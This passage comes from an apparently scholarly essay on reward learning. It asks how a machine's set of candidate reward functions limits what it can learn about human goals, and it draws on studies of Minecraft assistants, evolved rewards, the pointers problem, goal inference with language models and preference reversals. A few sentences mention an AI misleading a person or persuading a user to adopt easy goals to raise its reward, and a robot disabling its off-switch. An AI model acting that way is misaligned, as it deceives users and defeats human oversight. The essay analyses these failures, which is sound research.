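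To learn from the player's actions, the assistant also needs a model of how the player behaves. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared several models with the recordings. A model close to Boltzmann-rational, working alone, had finished 79% of the house after three minutes, compared with 25% for real people, and it predicted their individual actions badly. The best model to train the assistant with combined imitation of the recorded players with some planning.

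With this simulated partner, the assistant built about 26% of each house, and the partner's own actions fell from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built about 3%. Laidlaw and colleagues then ran a study with 16 people, each of whom built one house five times, first for practice and then alone or with different helpers. On a five-point scale, participants rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and an expert human's at 4.0.

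This is good evidence that a learner can cope with an enormous Θ, but it doesn't show that the set covers what people want to build, because the researchers assigned each participant a house from the same collection. Although the assistant had never seen those particular houses, it had seen many like them. A player who wanted something unlike them, such as a tower with no door, would have been a harder test.

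Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that one might extend their approach to chatbots by compiling a large dataset of written descriptions of tasks people might want done. Each description would serve as a possible goal, so whoever compiled the dataset would decide which tasks the assistant expected people to have.

### What a network leaves out

The Minecraft assistant also shows how a network's design can limit the candidates without anyone listing them. For each cell of the grid, its network outputs a probability for each of the ten block types. It cannot represent a wish for an eleventh type, or a wish about anything except the finished building. For example, no output corresponds to a player's wish to lay the roof last.

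The network outputs separate probabilities for each cell, which also limits the beliefs the assistant can represent. Suppose the player wants a house that is either all wood or all brick, with equal probability. For every wall cell, the network should give wood and brick a probability of 0.5 each. It would give the same probabilities if the player wanted a random patchwork of the two, so a single output cannot represent the belief that the walls will match. This matters little in this game because the reward counts each block separately, and the probabilities for each cell are enough to calculate the expected reward of placing a block. Once the player has laid a few bricks, the network can also raise its estimate for brick everywhere else. But if she would rather have no house than a patchwork, her reward depends on the combination of blocks, and these outputs would not be enough.

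Training data impose a different kind of limit. A network may be able to compute a reward function that training would never lead it to. Suppose a robot measures the brightness and warmth of the ground, and every training example has the same warmth. The target is the brightest thing in the examples, so the fitted reward rises with brightness. Lava glows more brightly than the target, so the robot scores it higher. The network could have represented a penalty for hot ground, but nothing in the examples favoured one. Warmth has no effect on the fitted reward because of where somebody collected the data, even though nobody decided that it does not matter. This kind of omission is easier to overlook than a missing feature in a list.

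### Theories of what moves people

Psychology and biology might supply a more principled list of candidates. Evolution shaped what animals find rewarding, so a designer could try to work out which reward functions it would have produced.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, simulated this. They separate fitness, a score for an agent's whole life, from reward, which the agent receives at each step and learns from. The optimal reward function is the one that gives agents the highest average fitness over a range of environments.

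In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by 1 for each step on which it is not hungry. Drinking adds nothing to fitness directly, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty. This reward function penalizes thirst directly, although thirst affects fitness only by preventing the agent from eating.

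The best penalty for thirst was 0.04, the difference between those two numbers. Agents with much stronger penalties drank so much that they ate too little. Given enough time, an agent rewarded only for eating could in principle learn that drinking leads to food, but a direct reward for relieving thirst speeds up this learning within one lifetime.

A second experiment produced something like curiosity. Food appeared in boxes, but only in the second half of the agent's life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions rewarded opening boxes, so agents opened empty ones during the first half and were ready when the food appeared.

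These results show how a designer can go wrong by inferring what an agent wants from its purpose. If she knew that only eating mattered for fitness and let Θ contain only rewards for eating, she would leave out the rewards related to thirst and play that the agents had. She can't learn from the simulations what to include instead, because the search covered only the reward functions that the researchers had defined. An agent could not have evolved a fondness for one corner of the grid, for example, since the reward depended only on hunger and thirst.

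Later simulations give the researcher a smaller role. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), agents inherit their reward functions from their parents. Births and deaths depend on each agent's age and energy, so no central procedure selects which agents survive and reproduce. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2024) tests an algorithm that changes an agent's rewards as its circumstances change, on the grounds that fixed rewards can limit how well the agent adapts. Both studies start from a form of reward that a person wrote.

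Juechems and Summerfield doubt that evolution can account for everything that people find rewarding. Their "reward paradox" is that nature, unlike a video game, awards no points. The taste of an apple is only a sensation, and the animal has to work out its value. Evolution may have fixed how hunger and fatigue affect that value, but a hamburger is also worth less to someone nervous about an exam, and even less to a committed vegetarian.

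They propose that people carry setpoints, or desired levels, on several dimensions at once, and that reward is whatever brings them closer to those levels. For food and water, let the distance be

D = √((shortfall of food)² + (shortfall of water)²)

Suppose a person is short of 1 unit of food and 3 of water. Her distance from her setpoints is √10, or 3.16. A unit of water reduces it to √5, or 2.24, which is a reward of 0.93. A unit of food reduces it only to 3, a reward of 0.16. After two units of water she is equally short of both, and one more unit of either gives a reward of 0.41. The value of a drink therefore changes over time even though her setpoints stay fixed.

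Juechems and Summerfield extend the idea of setpoints from hunger and thirst to money, moral worth and professional status, and suggest that people acquire such setpoints as they learn. The idea has a long history in physiology for hunger and thirst, but the extension is mainly a proposal. If it is right, a designer can't take the contents of Θ from biology alone, because much of what an adult wants depends on the life she has had. The designer would also have to include the person's thirst, bank balance and self-respect in the state, and an observer can see few of these.

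Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, also starts from evolved rewards, but he wants a definition of values that a machine could use. He thinks a list of preferences is not enough. In one psychological test, a child points to a tray with two treats or a tray with five, and gets the other one. Three-year-olds often point to the five even though they understand the rule. Someone who looked only at the outcomes would wrongly conclude that they prefer two treats.

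Preferences also give no guidance when the world changes. American law once gave landowners unlimited control of the air above their land. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change probably seemed acceptable because it made air travel possible and hardly weakened landowners' position. A machine that knew only the old preference, and not the reasons behind it, could not have reached that judgement.

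Sotala proposes instead that human values are concepts that cover situations in which a person has received rewards, and that come to feel good or bad in themselves. A machine would first find out what a person finds rewarding, then map her concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use this map to predict how she would rank new outcomes. Any concept could then be a value, so Θ would be as large as the person's stock of concepts, and her history would largely determine what it contains. Sotala concedes that the theory is not yet specific enough to make new predictions and does not fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires. The machine would also have to represent her concepts, which may be the hardest part.

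### Things that exist in the person's picture of the world

Suppose a woman wants her friend Ann to be happy. She can't observe Ann's happiness, so she infers it from Ann's voice, her messages and how often she goes out. Happiness is a latent variable in the woman's model of the world. The machine has its own model, which may contain sound waves, text and perhaps activity in Ann's brain. A reward function in Θ has to depend on something in the machine's model, and it isn't obvious which part of that model, if any, corresponds to Ann's happiness.

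The researcher John Wentworth named this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He argues that people's values depend on the latent variables in their own models of the world. Asking people to rank possible worlds would not avoid the problem, because nobody can examine a whole world and the machine would have to show them pictures or descriptions. Wentworth imagines two worlds, one of which has a genocide quietly taking place in an obscure country. If the machine does not already treat the genocide as important, the pictures probably won't show it, and he would rank the two worlds about equally.

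A machine that learned from such rankings would learn what looks good to people. According to *the pointers problem distilled*, it would treat a world full of suffering as acceptable if people could not see the suffering. The woman wants Ann to be happy, and merely believing that Ann is happy would not satisfy her.

Ann's happiness exists, but other things that people care about may have no counterpart in a more accurate model. A man who leaves flowers on a grave to please his late mother wants something that a machine's model may not contain. The machine could learn to value flowers on graves, or his feeling of having done his duty. Whether either is what he wants depends partly on facts about him that his behaviour doesn't reveal.

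Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a related problem in 2015, which he called ontology identification. Suppose programmers want a machine to make diamond, which they define as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. They show the machine how to find atoms in its model of the world. Then the machine learns more physics, and its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no separate entry for atoms. Diamond still exists, but the machine may no longer be able to find it. If so, a candidate reward function that was right when the designer wrote it no longer refers to anything in the machine's model.

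One response is to have the machine model the woman's picture of the world as well as its own, and define the candidates in her terms. People seem to do this with one another. But the machine then has to decide what to do where the two pictures disagree. If it aims at her estimate of Ann's happiness, it can succeed by misleading her, and if it aims at the nearest variable in its own picture, it may have picked the wrong one. A near match may not be enough, either. A follow-up post, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, argues that an approximate value function is almost never good enough once a machine optimises it hard. That is probably too strong as a general rule, since Abbeel and Ng's bound shows that an approximation that is close everywhere does little harm. But a variable such as "Ann smiles" can closely match "Ann is happy" in every situation so far and then fail to match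 it in one that the machine creates.

People may also care about many things they never act on. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx argues that a machine must therefore predict most of a person's values from a small sample. The 2025 version gives the Eiffel Tower being in Rome as an example of an outcome. Many people would presumably object to that, but hardly anyone has ever done anything that shows it.

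### Why something is always missing

A more careful designer would leave out less, but there is reason to think that no designer could include everything. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* assumes that the true reward is "too complex to codify exactly". *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, explains this by comparing rewards with contracts.

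Economists study how a principal, such as an employer, gets an agent, such as an employee, to do what she wants. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) summarises the argument that the ideal is a complete contingent contract, which would state what the agent must do in every circumstance. Even 20 conditions that may or may not hold, such as whether it is raining or whether the customer has paid, give more than a million combinations. Most of these will never occur, and the employer has not thought about most of them. Real contracts are therefore "usually, and maybe necessarily, incomplete".

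The analogy with contracts makes an omission look less like carelessness. Alice left out lava for the same reason that an employment contract doesn't mention most emergencies. The analogy fits a hand-written reward function best, but it extends to Θ. A set of candidates leaves the details to be inferred from behaviour, much as a contract may leave a price open, but the designer still has to foresee which details there are.

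Contracts work despite their gaps because shared expectations and courts help people fill those gaps. If a cleaner finds a wedding ring under the sofa, she gives it back, though her contract mentions only floors and windows. She knows what people generally expect, and a court would fill the gap in much the same way. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research into machines that could replicate the human thinking that connects an incomplete contract with these expectations and institutions.

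The cleaner can return the ring even if neither she nor her employer had ever thought about rings, because she can work out a new expectation on the spot. A learner with a fixed Θ can fill a gap only with what its features, data or network already allow.

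## Can a machine add candidates it was not given?

A machine can add candidates in a limited sense, since several methods let a learner construct reward functions that no designer wrote down. Depending on the method, what the designer still has to supply ranges from a list of simple features to a language model that can describe almost any goal.

### Combining the features it has

For the person who enjoys tea only when it is near, the designer had to add the feature "tea and near" by hand. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) presents an algorithm that can build such features instead. It starts from a large collection of component features and forms logical conjunctions of the ones that matter to the observed behaviour. "Tea and near" and "tea and not near" are both conjunctions of this kind.

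Choi and Kim's *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013) turned this idea into a Bayesian method. An expert supplies M simple features, called atomic features, and the reward is a weighted sum of conjunctions of them. Each conjunction includes, negates or omits each atomic feature, so there are at most 3ᴹ conjunctions.

Choi and Kim do not fix how many conjunctions the reward uses. Their prior, the Indian buffet process, is named after an imaginary queue of diners at a buffet with endless dishes, where the diners stand for atomic features and the dishes for conjunctions. Diner number i takes each dish that earlier diners have tried with a probability equal to the number who tried it divided by i, and then adds α/i new dishes on average. With M atomic features, the expected number of dishes is therefore α × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M). This is about 3.5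 when α = 1 and M = 18, so the prior favours short explanations but allows longer ones if the behaviour supports them.

They tested the method on GPS records of 500 trips by ten San Francisco taxis. The atomic features described the type of road, its speed limit, its number of lanes, whether it was one-way, and the angle of each turn. Counting each road type, speed band and so on separately gives 18 features and up to 387 million conjunctions, of which the method found nine. The heaviest penalty was for hard left turns, followed by turning on a highway, except for the soft right that leads to an exit. The method predicted 86.3% of turns, compared with 85.0% for a Bayesian method that used the atomic features without combining them and 77.1% for always taking the shortest path. For these drivers, at least, building new features improved predictions only slightly over using the expert's list.

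Choi and Kim assume that the list includes everything that might influence the reward, which they call a "small assumption". If drivers avoid a street because of its potholes, and nobody recorded potholes, no conjunction of listed features can represent that reason. Their paper from a year earlier, *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, instead used a Dirichlet process to leave open how many reward functions produced the data.

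### Starting from the behaviour

*Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli, 2017) does without the list of features. Its algorithm first fits a policy with k adjustable numbers to the demonstrations. This policy can be the best of its kind under a reward function only if no small change to the k numbers would raise its expected total reward. The algorithm works out the whole space of reward functions that meet this condition, then looks for one under which departing from the demonstrated policy lowers the expected total reward most.

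The designer still influences the size of the space by choosing the form of the policy, because a policy that describes the behaviour in more detail narrows the candidates, up to a point. With |S| states, |A| actions and k adjustable numbers in the policy, the functions that satisfy the condition form a space of at least |S||A| − k dimensions, and never fewer than |S|. In a kitchen with two places and two actions, a policy with one adjustable number leaves at least three dimensions out of four. With two adjustable numbers, it leaves at least two dimensions, and adding more numbers cannot reduce this further.

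Because the space comes from the behaviour, it always contains a reward function under which the fitted policy is optimal. This avoids the case where a person's actions fit nothing in Θ, but only because the method assumes that she wants whatever she regularly does. If she always leaves a tedious task until the last day, the method will look for a reward function that makes the delay worthwhile. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the method can leave the reward function open because it fixes the planner.

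Random errors are less of a problem. In a simulated taxi task, new learners trained on the recovered reward improved faster than learners trained on the true one, even when the expert sometimes acted at random. But the recovered reward covers only the states and actions that appear in the demonstrations. Metelli and colleagues suggest giving everything else a large penalty. A robot would then avoid a better kettle as strongly as lava if neither appeared in the demonstrations.

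Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, replace the yes-or-no condition with a scale. The closer the person's total reward under a reward function comes to the best possible total, the more compatible that function is with the demonstrations. So a candidate under which she earns 9 of a possible 10 points stays in consideration but ranks below one under which she earns all 10. The old ambiguity remains, since the all-zero reward function is perfectly compatible with anything she does.

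### Asking the person to teach a feature

When the coffee-carrying robot detected that it might be missing a feature, it could do little except learn less from the person's push. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot requests a "feature trace" when its estimate of β falls below a threshold. The person then moves the arm from a place where the missing feature is strong to a place where it is absent. To teach the robot about laptops, for example, she starts with the arm above a laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance.

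She does not have to give the robot any numbers. The robot assumes only that the feature gets weaker along the trace, apart from small errors, and that its value starts near 1 and ends near 0 on every trace. A trace with 39 recorded states, the average in their comparison with other methods, gives 39 × 38/2 = 741 ordered pairs of states. A neural network learns a function that fits these pairs, and the robot adds the function to its list of features with a weight of zero. The robot then goes back to the push it could not explain and updates its weights as usual.

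Bobu and colleagues compared this with training a neural network on demonstrations of the whole task. On a real robot arm, the rewards learned from traces were closer to the true ones, whatever the amount of data. A plausible reason is that a demonstration mixes the missing feature with everything else the person wants and rarely visits places she would avoid. A trace isolates the feature and can start in the place she most wants to avoid.

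Bobu and colleagues also asked 12 people to teach three features to a simulated arm, because the pandemic ruled out using the real one. The features these people taught were much closer to those an expert taught than to random ones. The rewards built from them were also better than those a network learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm. All 12 had a technical background, however, and the researchers told them which features to teach. Somebody who corrects a robot at home has to recognise which feature the robot is missing, and she may not know how to show it. Bobu and colleagues mention comfort as an example.

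The new feature can be any function the network can compute from its inputs, which were 27 numbers giving the positions of the joints and objects and the orientation of the robot's hand. When the network received both positions and orientations, it learned accidental correlations between them, so the researchers gave it only one or the other. Someone therefore had to know in advance whether the missing feature concerned where the cup was or how it was tilted. In either case, the network could not learn a preference about the temperature of the coffee, because no input measured it. The robot also asks only when its existing features explain the person's push badly. Sometimes the wrong features explain it well, as when people kept the cup away from their bodies and seemed to be avoiding the laptop.

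*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2022) extends the method to a robot that starts with no features. The extended method usually did better than the network trained on demonstrations, though the results were less clear when novices had taught the features in simulation.

### Goals in a person's own words

Ma and colleagues let people say what they want, which is faster than conveying something like "keep away from the laptop" through ten movements of a robot's arm. Their open-universe assistance game replaces the person's single θ in the usual definition with a set of goals, {θ₁, θ₂, …}, whose number and content can change. The game's state includes this set, so the transition function T gives the probabilities of the next set as well as of the next situation.

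Each goal is either true or false of a situation, and the reward is the number of current goals that the situation satisfies. This strongly restricts the form of the reward, although Ma and colleagues expect the framework to extend to richer descriptions. Suppose the shopper's goals are "vanilla cake", "for twelve" and "no dairy". A vanilla cake for twelve made with butter scores 2, and so does a dairy-free vanilla cake for four, but she would not consider them equally good if she is allergic to milk. An assistant that can influence her goals could also score more by persuading her to adopt many easy ones.

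An assistant can't solve this game exactly, since the possible goals are all the things a person might say. Ma and colleagues therefore offer an approximate method called GOOD, and say that they make "no claims of optimality or convergence". After each round of conversation it does the following:

1. A language model proposes new sets of goals, based on the existing sets and on what the person has just said. It may include goals that she has only hinted at.
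2. The method removes sets that no longer seem likely.
3. It ranks the remaining sets and passes the ranking to another language model, which chooses the next action or question.

One version of the ranking simply asks a language model for the likeliest set. The other asks it to compare the sets in pairs. A set earns 2 points for each comparison it wins and loses 2 for each defeat, with smaller adjustments for ties, and the method estimates its rate of winning as

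(win points + 1) / (win points + loss points + 2)

The assistant acts on a set if this estimate is at least 0.85 and its variance is small. Three wins and no defeats are enough, since they give an estimate of 7/8 = 0.875. After one defeat, a set needs eight wins.

This number measures how well a set of goals does against the others on the list, not the probability that the person has those goals. If she wants a lemon drizzle cake and the list contains only vanilla, chocolate and carrot cake, vanilla may win every comparison and pass the test.

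In one experiment, Ma and colleagues took 30 multiple-choice questions with five options each and rephrased every option four times, which gave 20 candidates per question. Ranking by pairs picked a correct candidate every time, while asking a model for the most likely one worked about 60% of the time. They then had a model write ten candidates for each question, without ensuring that the correct answer was among them. The accuracy of ranking by pairs fell to 33%, about the same as for the simpler methods, so a good method of choosing was of little help once a language model had to come up with the candidates. The questions were not about what people want, so the exact figures may not carry over to reward learning.

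The main experiments involved shopping for groceries, moving objects around a simulated house, and writing or repairing code. At least one version of GOOD did as well as or better than assistants that worked from the conversation, or a summary of it, without tracking goals, though it cost somewhat more to run. The differences in performance were larger for the household and coding tasks than for groceries, where many different baskets were acceptable.

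The users in these experiments were language models. The researchers gave each one a profile, such as a busy marketing manager with a nut allergy who loves lemon drizzle cake. Language models also scored most of the results. In a small check, human ratings correlated with the models' ratings at 0.99 for the grocery baskets and 0.85 for the household actions. Because each profile was complete before the conversation began, the simulated users revealed their wishes gradually but did not form new ones. The experiments therefore tested an assistant that starts without a list of goals, but they did not test the claim that it can follow a real person's changing goals.

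### Thirty recipes, listed and unlisted

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how useful a list of goals is. In its method, BALI, a robot helps someone cook. The person makes a vague request, such as "I want a sweet, healthy breakfast", and starts fetching ingredients. A language model proposes dishes that fit both the person's words and actions, and the robot plans a few steps ahead for the most likely ones.

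The robot can also ask a question, such as whether the dish should be warm or chilled. It asks when its uncertainty about the goal exceeds the penalty for interrupting her. This penalty is high just after a question and then declines. The robot measures uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when one goal has all the probability and greatest when the probability is spread evenly across the goals.

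Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated sessions in which a cook made one of 30 recipes. The robot had the list of recipes in the closed case but not in the open case. The table gives the average number of unnecessary steps per session and the percentage of the time the robot's best guess was right. The figures for asking questions come from the smaller of two language models.

| Method | Extra steps, closed | Extra steps, open | Best guess right, closed | Best guess right, open |
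|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone (small) | 6.20 | 13.09 | 54% | 56% |
| GOOD (2024 version) | 4.98 | 13.44 | 49% | 57% |
| BALI without questions | 1.92 | 4.90 | 63% | 58% |
| BALI with questions | 1.64 | 4.10 | 64% | 75% |

Every method wasted at least twice as many steps without the list. A larger language model reduced BALI's figure in the open case to 3.12, still nearly double the figure with the list. The robot wasted no steps when it had both the list and a large collection of ways to make each recipe.

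The guesses are harder to interpret. With questions, BALI surprisingly guessed right more often without the list than with it. This could be because free descriptions were matched to recipes more loosely, since "pasta with tomato sauce" might count as correct for several dishes. The number of wasted steps is probably the safer comparison because it doesn't depend on how guesses are scored. The task partly explains GOOD's poor results, because GOOD learns from conversation and ignores what the cook does.

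In the open case the cook still made one of the same 30 recipes, all of them pastas, stews, salads, oatmeals, smoothies or parfaits. A language model's training text includes many dishes like these. The experiment therefore shows that a robot can manage without a list of ordinary goals, though with some disadvantage, but it provides little evidence about goals that nobody would think of. BALI's questions have a related weakness. If the robot has generated only one dish that fits, its uncertainty is low and it has no reason to ask, even if that dish is wrong.

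Two papers from 2026 also draw their candidates from language models. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* describes a customer service assistant that repeatedly asks a model for one plausible account of what the customer is trying to do, and then for an action that suits that account. If the model gives the same account every time, the assistant will seem certain, even if that account is wrong and is only the one the model produces most readily. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* gives a model a formal description of a robot's task and the person's situation, and asks it to name the goals that the robot's instructions left out. The most fully worded version of the prompt also states that the robot has only some of the person's goals, whereas a household robot would first have to discover that some were missing.

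### Is the larger set fixed too?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that nobody can learn a basic concept by testing hypotheses. Suppose a child learns a new word by guessing that it means "green or square" and checking the guess against examples. To make the guess, she must already be able to think "green or square". By testing, she can find out which of her possible thoughts is correct, but she can't gain a thought she couldn't already have.

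His argument applies to every machine in this section. From the start, Choi and Kim's algorithm could represent every conjunction it eventually used, and the feature a person teaches Bobu and colleagues' robot is a function its network could already compute. If "fixed set" means everything the learner could ever represent, all of these methods have one.

The psychologist Amy Perfors accepts this but denies that it makes learning trivial. In *Bayesian Models of Cognition: What's Built in After All?* (2012), she distinguishes the hypotheses a learner could represent (its latent hypothesis space) from those it is actually considering (its explicit hypothesis space). She has compared the latent space to the documents a typewriter could produce. Their range is endless, though it includes no paintings, and only a few of them have been written so far. Writing a new one is still an achievement, even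 though the typewriter could always have produced it.

Under her distinction, the objection that a designer must list every goal in advance applies to a fixed explicit set, and the methods above remove the need for such a list. Rewards that depend on the pothole nobody recorded are missing from the latent set. A learner can't add them by inference, but a person can enlarge the latent set, for instance by fitting the robot with a thermometer so that its rewards can depend on temperature.

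A language model's latent set contains nearly everything that people can put into words, so the more important limit is how likely the model is to propose a given goal. If the right goal has a 1% chance of appearing in each proposal, ten independent proposals will include it less than 10% of the time. At a 10% chance, they will include it 65% of the time. The algorithm that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested on word-guessing corrects for words that are proposed too readily, but this kind of correction cannot recover a goal that is never proposed.

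A sentence also doesn't fully specify a reward function. To turn "No dairy" into one, something must decide which baskets satisfy it, and in GOOD a language model does this. This is mostly harmless for dairy, but a goal such as "a nice evening" leaves nearly everything open, so the reward function depends largely on how the model interprets "nice". The user can read the goal and agree with it without learning what the assistant will do.

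### Making room for a newcomer

Bayes' rule doesn't specify what to do when a new candidate arrives. In 1970 the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony proposed reserving some probability for a "catch-all", the hypothesis that none of the named hypotheses is correct. A new hypothesis then receives part of that probability.

The learner in the earlier example, with β = 1, saw seven teas and three coffees from a person who was taking the nearer cup. This time it starts with a prior of 0.45 on A, 0.45 on B and 0.10 on "something else". Only after the ten visits, a generator proposes candidate C, which values the nearer cup, and the learner moves a tenth of the prior on "something else", 0.01, to C.

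The likelihoods of the ten visits under A, B and C are in the ratio e⁷ : e³ : e¹⁰, or about 1,097 : 20 : 22,026. Multiplying each by its candidate's prior gives 493, 9 and 220. The table shows the resulting probabilities, assuming one of the named candidates is right.

| Candidate | Prior | After ten visits, before C arrives | After C arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, values tea | 0.45 | 0.982 | 0.6827 |
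| B, values coffee | 0.45 | 0.018 | 0.0125 |
| C, values the nearer cup | 0.01 | – | 0.3048 |

Adding C lowers the probabilities of A and B by the same proportion, so A remains about 55 times as probable as B. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013) call this pattern reverse Bayesianism, and derive it from assumptions about how a person's choices should change when she becomes aware of new possibilities. Their rule needs no probability held in reserve, because a new candidate's share comes from the old ones, but it doesn't specify how large that share should be.

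The learner in the example also used the old visits to assess C. If it had ignored them and given C a probability of 0.01 when it was added, A would have kept about 0.97, and C would not have overtaken it until the person had taken a nearer coffee five more times. In *New Theory about Old Evidence*, Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn (2016) defend using old evidence to assess new hypotheses. Their "open-minded Bayesianism" keeps a catch-all hypothesis, splits it when a new hypothesis appears, and applies the old evidence to the new hypothesis while leaving the ratios among the old ones unchanged. This is safe only if a late candidate such as C gets no more prior probability than it would have had at the start.

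Keeping the old ratios is not always right, either. Suppose the learner realises that someone who takes the nearer cup out of laziness may still prefer tea or coffee when the two are equally close. It divides C's share evenly between a lazy tea lover and a lazy coffee lover. The total weight for liking tea is now 493 + 110 = 603, and for liking coffee it is 9 + 110 = 119, so the odds that she likes tea fall from 55 to 1 to about 5 to 1. They fall because her seven choices of tea are little evidence that she likes it if she was only taking the nearer cup. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson (2021) use examples of this sort against reverse Bayesianism in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*. A defender can correctly reply that the ratio between the original candidates, in which laziness played no part, has not changed, but a robot choosing a drink for her needs the odds that she likes tea.

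The catch-all has its own difficulty because "something else" makes no predictions. If the ten visits could have any probability from 0 to 1 under the catch-all, its probability after those visits could be anywhere from 0 to 0.99. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this kind of vagueness and represent the catch-all by a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. The learner can then still compare A with B, but it can't determine how probable it is that both are wrong.

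A machine that has to act needs a figure for how well "something else" predicts the person's choices. Suppose the designer decides that it predicts each drink with a probability of one half. After the ten visits, and before anyone thinks of C, the probability of "something else" has fallen from 0.10 to 0.09, although it is the correct hypothesis, because A predicts the drinks somewhat better. The robot in the off-switch example let the person stop it only if the probability that its plan was bad exceeded 0.27. If it counts all of "something else" as bad and adds the probability of B, the total is about 0.11, so it still disables the switch. To make it wait, the designer would have had to give "something else" a prior of about 0.28.

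## Do people have settled wants for the candidates to describe?

A catch-all hypothesis allows for a want that nobody has listed, but it still assumes that the person has a definite want for the machine to find. The assistance game makes the same assumption, because θ is drawn before anyone acts and the person knows it. Psychologists have evidence that people often construct a preference while choosing or answering a question. If so, there may sometimes be no true θ until somebody asks, and its value may depend on how they ask.

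### Two bets and two questions

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed people pairs of bets such as this one:

- a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The two bets pay almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Participants first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and priced each. If both answers come from one utility function, anyone who chooses the safe bet should also give it the higher price.

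The table shows how often this failed. The percentages follow from the proportions that Lichtenstein and Slovic report.

| Participants | What they had to name | Of those choosing the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | Of those choosing the long shot, priced the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 173 | Lowest selling price, imaginary bets | 83% | 6% |
| 66 | Highest buying price, imaginary bets | 51% | 27% |
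| 14 | Lowest selling price, real bets | 56% | 11% |

In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants reversed in every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet, putting a higher price on the long shot. Choices split about evenly between the two kinds of bet, but the long shot got the higher price 88% of the time. Participants did not seem indifferent when they chose. Most never used the mildest of four ratings for the strength of their preference, and their ratings were as high when they later reversed as when they did not.

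The third experiment made carelessness unlikely. Each participant saw every pair three times and heard what he had chosen before, and the last choice was binding. When a participant priced a bet, a roulette wheel produced an offer. If the offer was at least as high as his price, the experimenter bought the bet for that amount, and otherwise the participant played it. Under these rules, he does best to name exactly what the bet is worth to him. If it is worth $4 to him and he asks for $6, he misses an offer of $5.

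Lichtenstein and Slovic think the two questions make people process the bets differently. Someone naming a price starts from the amount she could win and adjusts it downwards for the odds and the possible loss, but not far enough. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. In the first experiment, selling prices for long shots were on average $3.56 above what the bets would pay, while prices for safe bets were 7 cents below. In the second experiment, more people priced the long shot higher when its prize was larger relative to the safe bet's (a correlation of 0.55), but this ratio was almost uncorrelated with choices (−0.03). The sizes of the possible losses affected choices but not prices.

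The economists Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, tried to eliminate preference reversals and failed. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also found them among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, both for bets that lose money on average and for bets that make money. Collins and James (2015) note, however, that Cox and Grether reduced them in 1996, and in some experiments repetition and feedback have left reversals about as common in one direction as in the other, as random error would. These experiments fit both the idea that practice helps people discover what they already wanted and the idea that it gives them a ranking they did not have before.

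Someone whose preferences reverse chooses the safe bet over the long shot but puts a higher price on the long shot. Suppose a learner has two candidates for her reward function, one valuing the safe bet at 1 more than the long shot and the other doing the opposite, with equal priors and β = 1. Each choice of the safe bet multiplies the odds that she prefers it by e, and each higher price for the long shot divides them by e. Five choices and two pairs of prices give odds of e³, or about 20 to 1, that she prefers the safe bet, while two choices and five pairs of prices give the same odds that she prefers the long shot. The learner's conclusion depends on which question she was asked more often, and more questions in the same proportions only make it more confident.

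A defender can reasonably say that her choices reveal a settled preference and her prices contain a mistake, since starting from the prize and adjusting too little looks like an error. But her choices also depend heavily on some features of the bets and hardly at all on others, and the data do not show whether choosing or pricing brings out her real preference. Trusting her choices over her prices is another normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

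### Desirability without stored values

If people do not store a value for each option, there has to be some other way for them to come to prefer one. Srivastava and Schrater (2015), in *Learning What to Want*, propose a model in which a person remembers only past occasions. Each memory records the context, the options in it and whether she found an option acceptable. When she faces a new set of options, the desirability of option x is

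(sum over contexts of: how often x was acceptable there × weight of that context) / (sum of the weights)

The weight of a context is the probability of meeting x there, multiplied by the probability that the context is relevant now. A context is more relevant if it shares more options with the present choice.

Their example is an old thought experiment in which a diner orders salmon when the menu offers salmon and steak, but switches to steak on hearing that the restaurant also serves frog legs. Suppose she has found salmon acceptable 70% of the time and steak 30% on short menus, and the reverse on menus with frog legs. Once the waiter mentions frog legs, she gives the short-menu context a weight of 0.4 and the other 0.6. Salmon's desirability is now 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46 and steak's is 0.54. A utility function that gives each dish a single number cannot produce both choices.

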